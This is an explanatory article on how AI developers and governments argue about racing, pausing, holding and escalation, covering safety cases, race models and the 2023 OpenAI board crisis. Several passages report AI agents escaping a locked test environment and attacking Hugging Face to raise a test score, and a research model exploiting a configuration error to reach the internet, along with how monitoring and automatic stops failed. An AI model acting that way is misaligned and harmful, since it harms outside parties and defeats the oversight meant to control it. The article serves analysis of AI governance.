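# How AI companies and governments argue internally about racing, pausing and escalation

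## What is being decided, and who takes part?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. For each new model, a company has to decide whether to train it, how quickly, and who may use it. Executives, researchers, directors and sometimes government officials argue over these decisions, mostly in private, while rivals build their own models and the evidence about danger is incomplete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risks depends on what the people who build AI and the societies that govern it choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw.

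On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported on one of these arguments while it was still going on. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some would keep future frontier models for internal use only, some would stop training new ones, and some expect researchers to find a fix. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which shifts the argument from release back to training and the company's own use of its models.

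### Five decisions inside the word "pause"

Two people in that dispute could both favour "a pause" but mean different things by it. A company faces at least five decisions about a model, and it can say yes to one and no to the next.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. Training usually starts with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict text from a huge body of data. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards attempts that pass a test. Because the model changes during the run, whether to continue is a separate decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

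Then the company has to decide whether its own staff may use the model. Unreleased models did some of the year's most striking work and caused some of its worst safety incidents, so limiting a model to internal use is not necessarily the cautious choice. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years, that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude. She also mentions the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) escaped a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

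The last two decisions are whether to let a few chosen customers use a model and whether to open it to everyone. Mills reports that some people see a further possibility, in which a company keeps its strongest models internal and outsiders can use them only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the same process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During training, when nobody can yet be sure how the model will behave, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and monitoring. As more people get access, it relies more on system-level controls and on alignment, the model's tendency to do what its developers intend. An argument that justifies one stage therefore does not automatically justify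 the next. For example, a strong sandbox is a good reason to let a training run continue but almost no reason to release the resulting model to customers.

Journalists confuse these decisions even when reporting a single announcement. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, accurately called this a training delay. UA.News (2026) used a broader headline, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, although the article explained that smaller-scale research had continued. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, first wrote that Anthropic was delaying the release of its next model, which is a different decision, but correctly described the pretraining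 delay later in the article.

### Racing, pausing, pacing, holding

Racing means choosing a faster pace or fewer precautions because a rival might otherwise get ahead. A company is racing if it cuts a month of testing short because a competitor has announced a launch, but not if it ships just as quickly because the tests went well. Outsiders can rarely see the motive. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no single company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. Their testimony is evidence of the pressure, but it doesn't show that any particular decision was a case of racing. OpenAI's leaders distinguish racing from ordinary competition. In the statement covered by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they endorse an industry where many companies succeed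 and reject "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

A pause is a temporary stop to a named activity, such as a training run, a kind of experiment or internal use of a model. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September 2026 and gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. When a pause is reported, it is useful to ask which activity stopped and what has to happen before it restarts.

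A hold is a decision not to release a finished model, or to restrict who may use it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The hold and OpenAI's training pause came days apart, but thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training had been paused, and that the company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning.

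Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Anthropic's new waiting period is an example. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. A pause can also be part of pacing, as when Anthropic delayed the pretraining run but continued its other work.

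"Escalation" has two senses in these debates. Internal escalation means passing a concern up to someone with more authority in an organisation. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes how this went badly in OpenAI's September incident. An automatic monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and somebody ended it manually two and a half hours later.

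Strategic escalation means making a rivalry between companies or states more intense or more dangerous. A government would be escalating if it answered a rival's new model by lifting safety rules for its own developers. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI quoted by Axios, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A state that escalates a rivalry makes the next pause harder to agree on, whereas an engineer who escalates a concern may lead to a pause.

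### Frameworks, safety cases and the parts of a deliberation

When companies argue about a case, they start from a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies write these policies in advance so that people commit to a standard before they know which product it will delay.

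A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use them. In late September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI and conceded that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. By 9 November, Diario TI reports, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI could hardly have reached aviation's standard in six weeks, so many of the approved safety cases are probably much less rigorous than the ideal.

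How people use frameworks and safety cases depends on the deliberation structure, which has six parts: who takes part, what information they may see, what is on the agenda, who decides and by what rule, who has the right to call a stop, and what goes into the record. OpenAI's September guidelines touch on all six, and *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team that wants to train a model prepares a safety case. A second employee then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The file goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

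The participants are the training team, the dissenter and the reviewers, who work from the safety case and the attack on it. Each reviewer has a veto, so approval must be unanimous. A separate right to stop determines who can halt something already approved without waiting for another meeting. The confusion in September was over this right. OpenAI automates part of it by pausing training if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. To keep a record, OpenAI wants tamper-proof logs of what its agents did, and it wants auditors and the relevant board committee to have access to the safety case.

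The agenda gets the least attention but may matter most. Under this procedure, reviewers ask whether one run is safe enough. Some of the employees in Mills' account ask whether the company should build stronger models at all, and a run-by-run review gives them no obvious occasion to raise that question. OpenAI also said the guidelines were still being put into practice, so they are better evidence of what the company intends than of how it decides.

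### Who takes part

The people involved know different things and hold different powers. The table gives the usual pattern, with much variation between companies and countries.

| Participant | What they can see | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Internal reports, finances and talks with officials; the model's behaviour mostly in summary | Schedule, computing budget, release dates |
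| Researchers and engineers | The model itself, its logs and its failures | Their own work, and whether they stay |
| Safety staff | Test results, alerts, incident reports | The evidence in a safety case; sometimes a veto |
| Policy staff | Draft laws and the mood among officials | The wording of public commitments |
| Board | What managers and auditors bring to it | The chief executive's job; oversight committees |
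| Investors | Prospectuses, financial results, the press | Capital and the share price |
| Regulators | What law or agreement obliges companies to hand over | Investigations, fines and, where a statute allows it, orders to stop |
| Security agencies | Intelligence on foreign programmes and on attempts to steal models | Warnings and advice to heads of government |

The people who watch a model most closely seldom decide when it is released. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. Such a gap is likely where leaders read summaries while researchers read logs, but employees might also make this complaint because they had lost an argument.

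The board's role is easy to overestimate. OpenAI writes that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording does not specify which determinations reach either body.

Investors gained influence at Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Inc. Russia points out that they expect models to keep improving, while extra safety checks can delay products and raise costs. Governments have also become more involved. According to Axios, the Trump administration took on the role of gatekeeper in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Amodei wants to write a similar role into law. UA.News reports that under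 his proposals, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

His September essay adds the embedded evaluator, who fits none of the rows above. This is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei names METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluator would see roughly what the staff see without depending on the company for promotion. He describes the evaluator's role as checking, reporting and helping to assess, without a veto.

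### Why the evidence is uneven

Much of what outsiders know about these arguments comes from leaks. Mills has two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but few compared with the workforces of two large companies, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. Neither company denies the debate in the replies she quotes, which is some evidence that it is taking place.

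Company statements are fuller and come sooner, but the company chooses what goes into them. They are most trustworthy when they embarrass the company, as OpenAI's account of its two and a half hours of confusion does. Anthropic's delayed pretraining run is harder to judge. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. It still concludes that something was delayed, because Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Court records have a similar strength, because witnesses testify under oath and lawyers obtain emails that no company would choose to publish. But they cover only disputes that reached court, often long afterwards, and each side picks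 the documents that help it.

There are few independent studies. According to Inc. Russia, the developers of the models at the centre of the November dispute keep the details private, so outsiders cannot yet check the seriousness of the threats that employees describe.

Publishing more numbers is less useful when they can't be compared between companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released some of the company's internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. He proposed that developers agree on a level they will not pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the scores are not comparable between companies. Models read text in fragments called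 tokens, and log-perplexity per token is the total prediction error divided by the number of tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 91 units, a model that splits it into 130 tokens scores 0.70, while one that splits it into 182 tokens scores 0.50 and looks far more advanced. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach a naive common limit sooner. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, and Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements alongside perplexity.

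## How does competition bias a decision about slowing down?

A company that is thinking about slowing down has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI on the teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, writes that a company in this position tends to justify steps that, taken alone, would be bad for everyone else. It argues that they improve its chance of beating a rival whose victory would be worse for the world. People can make this argument sincerely, which makes it hard to dismiss in a meeting.

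### The argument for racing

The full argument against slowing down has four premises: a rival is close behind, the rival would be less careful, our slowing down would not slow the rival, and being first would let us make the technology safer. A director who thinks each premise is 80% likely and independent of the others should put the probability that all four are true at only about 41%.

**A rival is close.** The best defence of this assumption is that the leading American companies do overtake one another within months. But Saunders points out that a close follower may be unable to pass, because it may have kept up largely by copying the leader's methods and would have nobody to copy once it drew level. He also warns companies against racing "your own shadow", which means assuming the race is close without checking. Cold War governments made similar mistakes about each other's arsenals.

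**The rival would be less careful.** This argument is most persuasive when the rival is an authoritarian state, because people then also worry about what the state would do with an AI system that works as intended. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states. Saunders shares this fear, but he is more afraid that both sides will speed up and cut corners.

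The premise is weaker between American companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Yet Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Anyone who accepts that can't rely much on their own company being more careful. Staff at every company can also argue that theirs is more careful than the others, and they can't all be right.

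One argument against slowing down is that rivals would not slow down too. Customers, investors and researchers can move to whichever company keeps going, and the employees who signed the pacing petition said that no company could step back alone. However, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader's progress speeds up its rivals, they should slow somewhat when the leader does, though perhaps not much.

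The premise also concerns a company that slows down alone, so it supports seeking an agreement at least as much as racing. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. Saunders thinks negotiation demands little compared with racing, and notes that never trying it guarantees failure. The practical obstacle is that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, which is why Amodei wants government support for them.

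**Being first lets us make things safer.** Amodei gives the best defence of this argument, which he calls the "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for a company in the lead, but still works to some extent for one that is behind. He adds that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His evidence is his experience at his own company, which supports being influential more clearly than being first.

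A lead can also give a developer time to work on safety. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but today's models are far better research subjects. The extra time helps only if the leader uses it for this work. Saunders therefore wants companies to write down when they would stop racing, for instance once their lead is large enough or the rival has changed. They would also need a plan for moving staff from building more capable models to making existing ones reliable. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That commitment is weaker, because an employee could not tell from it which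 test result would require the company to stop.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a simple game. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

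A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

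- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d*.

Overtaking has no benefit as long as *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without making overtaking worthwhile is min(1, *d*/*e*), which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

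Suppose enmity, which determines how much the follower would mind losing, is 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, it can maintain 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%. If enmity fell to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for total safety. Reassuring a rival can therefore improve safety as much as extending the lead.

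Real companies have to estimate both numbers, and a mistake can greatly increase the risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 but believes its lead is 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.2. It then runs an 80% risk when it could have stayed in front with a 20% risk.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the lead, is harmful in a less obvious way. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 but believes its lead is 0.4 will choose a safety level of 0.8, and the follower can pass it with any safety level below 0.7. A follower that watches closely and cuts safety only as much as it needs to will win with about a 30% chance of disaster. But a follower that expected a ruthless race and had already dropped its safety level to 0.1 will win with a 90% chance of disaster. People debating internally whether to race therefore most need accurate estimates of the size of the lead and of what the rival wants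 and expects.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
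| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is just behind. Without any information about where it stands, it assumes that it is as likely to win as anyone else and has no particular reason to take them.

This finding does not mean that a company should stop estimating its lead. The safest case requires everyone to be ignorant of capabilities, and a company that races because of a rumour already has a belief about them, which may be wrong. The finding matters more for publication, because public comparisons of capability could make a close race worse, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need.

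In this very simple model, teams compete in one race with one winner, their capabilities never change, and they can gain speed only by cutting safety. Its percentages illustrate how the factors interact and are not forecasts for any real company.

### How large are the leads?

Public estimates of real leads are much rougher than the *d* in the formula. Saunders saw a relatively close race in the benchmark scores of American companies' released models, but could not tell how good the competitors were relative to one another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a more recent commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, thezvi says he thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when GPT-6 Astra impressed users. In his view, Claude Opus 5.5 then gave Anthropic "the clearly best offering" again, at least until OpenAI's next models. On that view, the lead can change within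 a few months. But this is one commentator's opinion of how useful the released products are, and both companies also have unreleased models.

The estimates for China are vaguer still. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the frontier to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "are closing the gap". It gives no figure. Amodei writes that the United States has a lead and that coordinated pacing would preserve it. Both can be true, since a gap can shrink without disappearing, but a board could not use either claim to work out how long it could safely wait. Saunders says that anyone who wants to race China should consult people who track the construction of Chinese data centres, rather than rely on rough calculations of how quickly China could build them.

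A company considering a three-month pause needs to know whether its rival would be ahead afterward. If the rival is five months behind and continues at the same pace, the company still has a two-month lead when it restarts. The lead may be larger if the rival has been copying the company's work, since the pause leaves it less to copy. If some of the company's researchers join the rival during the pause, the lead may be smaller. An estimate of the rival's lag as a range of months, with its assumptions about copying and staff, is more useful in this debate than the claim that a rival is close.

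### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, too many risky projects would go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people can each take an action alone, and each relies on their own estimate of its value, the person with the highest estimate decides for everybody.

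In a simple example, five developers are each deciding whether to train a dangerous model. Its true value to the world is −1, so nobody should train it. None of the developers is reckless or biased, but their estimates of that value have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer therefore has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that the model is worth training. The chance that at least one of the five makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵, or about 58%. With ten developers, it is about 82%.

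Developers can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before they decide. If that is impractical, each can ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one version of the model, when there are two developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54. When there are four, the estimate should be above 1. A group can also take a majority vote that all members follow, even those who still disagree.

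A vote limited to frontier developers leaves out many of the sceptics, because companies that build frontier models have already concluded that building them is worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the ability to act only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. Voting cancels out independent errors, but the developers' errors are probably not independent, because these companies read much of the same research and have similar financial interests.

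The curse also applies in reverse when everyone has to cooperate. If a joint pause ends as soon as one company leaves, the company with the lowest opinion of the pause decides whether it continues.

Critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse is much of a problem in practice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. They also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse does not affect every group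 of independent agents. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, because agents who allow for the curse can avoid much of the harm.

These objections are strongest for actions like whistleblowing, where society can usually tolerate a mistake, and weaker for training a model that might cause a catastrophe.

### Money, past decisions and staff

Some of the pressure to continue comes from inside the company. Investors had bought about $93.5 billion of Anthropic's stock, 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, when its initial public offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined stake of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. That averages about $44 million per person, though companies distribute shares unevenly. *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial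 Express, 2026) puts Amodei's estimated net worth at $19.8 billion at the offer price. If news of a long pause cut the share price by 10%, he would lose nearly $2 billion and the employees together about $23 billion.

Outside shareholders have less direct power than these sums suggest. thezvi reports that a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The pressure therefore comes mainly from the founders' and employees' wealth and the company's need to raise more money later. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, which weakens the selfish motive, but they still have a reason to want a high share price.

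Anthropic has also committed to around $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure quoted by thezvi. That is roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Anthropic could probably afford a short training pause, especially since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and could keep selling its existing models. A pause long enough to stop revenue growing would be much harder to afford.

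In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors in the filing that it would not limit the pace of frontier development alone, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. This language is partly legal caution, because a prospectus has to list what could hurt shareholders. Going public also left room for some delay, as Anthropic announced 11 days after trading began that it had postponed a pretraining run.

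OpenAI may soon face the same pressure. In *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), The Paypers expects OpenAI to seek a listing as early as 2027, and cites two Reuters sources who said OpenAI had hurried to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

People also find it hard to abandon a course they chose themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which is different from internal or strategic escalation. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play a manager dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some made the first allocation themselves, while others inherited it. After bad results, the students who had made the first allocation put more new money into the failing part than those who had inherited it. The money was imaginary, so the experiment is weak evidence about how strongly the bias affects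 executives in the middle of a training run.

Finishing a nearly complete run can also be reasonable, because the remaining cost is small. A fair test is whether somebody who had no part in starting the run would pay that cost and accept the remaining risk. Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest involved in such decisions. He doubts that people who have worked hard to build a system and make it safe can think critically about how it might go wrong.

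Fear of losing researchers can also bias a company against pausing. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a sudden pause would disrupt the work of the people who make models more capable, who often have high status, long-standing connections and valuable knowledge. If they joined a rival, the pausing company would lose ground and the rival would speed up, so the pause might bring the danger closer. The author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the companies govern themselves and gives no data on how many people would leave. One reader replied that software companies often move people between very different teams, and that reorganising the biggest teams would be unusual but possible. The reader also thought that support jobs, such as keeping servers running, would change much less than research jobs.

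Staff can also push a company toward pausing. Saunders resigned from OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders, and Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. A company that refuses to pause could lose people like these. *Employee Incentives* recommends warning staff early, offering them paid leave and keeping an up-to-date plan for moving them to other work. Readers of the post added that each employee could agree on a "pause role" in advance, and that most of their pay should be in a form that keeps its value if capability work stops.

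## Which factions form inside AI companies, and how do they win?

Employees who want their company to slow down usually find colleagues who agree, and so do employees who want it to keep going. A few disagreements have recurred for years at OpenAI and Anthropic. The groups that form around them are loose, and some of the best-known participants have changed sides.

The oldest disagreement is between safety and product teams, which compete for staff and computing power. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026, a former employee named Campbell testified that OpenAI could hardly achieve its mission without safety work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed massive computing power, but called it "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A product manager could reply that sales pay for safety research.

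Researchers also clash with the staff who deal with governments. A lobbyist's job is to protect the company from laws that would hurt it, but a researcher who thinks the technology is dangerous may want those laws.

A newer disagreement divides the safety-minded staff themselves. Some of the people who spoke to Mills think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the strongest models, which gives them a reason to train the next one, since researchers need it to study the problem. Others see training that model as the danger and want the companies to stop training new ones.

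These groups get their way by different means. Directors have votes, and executives control the computing power and most of the information. Researchers are hard to replace, so they can threaten to leave, and they can attract public attention. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message had more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

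### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the directors, Ilya Sutskever, was also a co-founder and the chief scientist. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that he spent months gathering evidence and wrote a memo about Altman for the board. Another director, Helen Toner, testified that the decision to fire Altman started with Sutskever confiding in her.

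One of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman on the evening of Thursday 16 November, and by noon on Friday Altman knew he had been fired. That account comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). In a public statement quoted by Neuron Makers, an online history of the industry, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day.

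Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, had roughly one minute's notice of Altman's firing, according to the timeline in Neuron Makers. On Saturday, investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Talks about Altman's return stalled on Sunday over who would control the board, and the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear.

At 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* reported that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. By 6:49, it was reporting that staff would quit unless the board resigned. According to Fortune (2023), those who signed the staff letter threatened to follow Altman to his new Microsoft research group. Neuron Makers reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

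Sutskever also signed, publicly regretted his part in the firing and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out why the board had fired Altman, but he left the role of chief executive before then. Altman returned five days after his firing, and Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

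### Why the board lost

The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees work for his successor. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, forced the board to back down by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. With that guarantee, employees risked almost nothing by threatening to quit and would have risked fairly little by leaving. Otherwise, an employee who made the threat might have ended up leaving with only a few others and no salary.

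Nobody can know how many signers would have left. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman. Others may have signed because nine in ten of their colleagues had, and a missing name would have been noticeable. Staff who owned part of the company also had a financial reason to keep it intact. Sutskever estimated at the trial that his stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But the directors had to judge the threat as it stood on Monday, and even if only half the signers had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 350 people.

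The directors also made little use of what they knew. They had a memo and months of evidence, but they gave the public one sentence about candour. Nadella testified that this language "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so deeply invested in OpenAI, and that the board could have told him about the incidents behind it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. He was also very worried that employees would leave en masse. More detail probably wouldn't have won him over, because his priority was continuity for Microsoft's customers, and Altman's return offered that. It might have had more effect on the staff, who knew Altman and had to decide whether to back him without being able to check the accusation.

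Finally, the directors had few allies among OpenAI's managers. Murati also had serious complaints about Altman. In testimony, she described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Yet the board passed over her after two days. When Sutskever changed sides, the remaining directors lost their main witness and the only member of their group who worked at OpenAI.

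### How far was safety the issue?

CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She did not describe a vote to stop a particular model. The testimony supports a narrower account of the crisis than the one many people remember, in which those who feared AI fought those who wanted to sell it.

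Safety still mattered here, because directors cannot oversee risks they do not hear about. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial, report that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Murati's evidence is more serious because, if she is right, Altman, the chief executive, misled a senior colleague about a safety check. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Dupré (2026) recounts that Murati testified he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

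Altman disputes this account. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. Some of the witnesses against him had interests of their own. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Musk, whose lawyers had reason to make Altman look dishonest, owns another. But the witnesses testified under oath, and Murati and Toner described similar behaviour. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That verdict does not settle who was right in 2023, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from a charity into a profit-oriented company.

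### Leaving instead of threatening to leave

OpenAI's staff won in 2023 without leaving. The safety-minded groups that did leave, before and after that year's crisis, were much smaller and had less effect on the company.

The earlier group left in 2020 and 2021. Seven OpenAI leaders, including Amodei, founded Anthropic over doubts about safety. They gave up their say in OpenAI's decisions and gained complete control of a smaller company, which grew into one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic can now put pressure on OpenAI by competing for its recruits and customers. It also adds another company to the race, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests can make disaster more likely. Public accounts of the split come mostly from the people who left, who have a reason to present it as a matter of principle.

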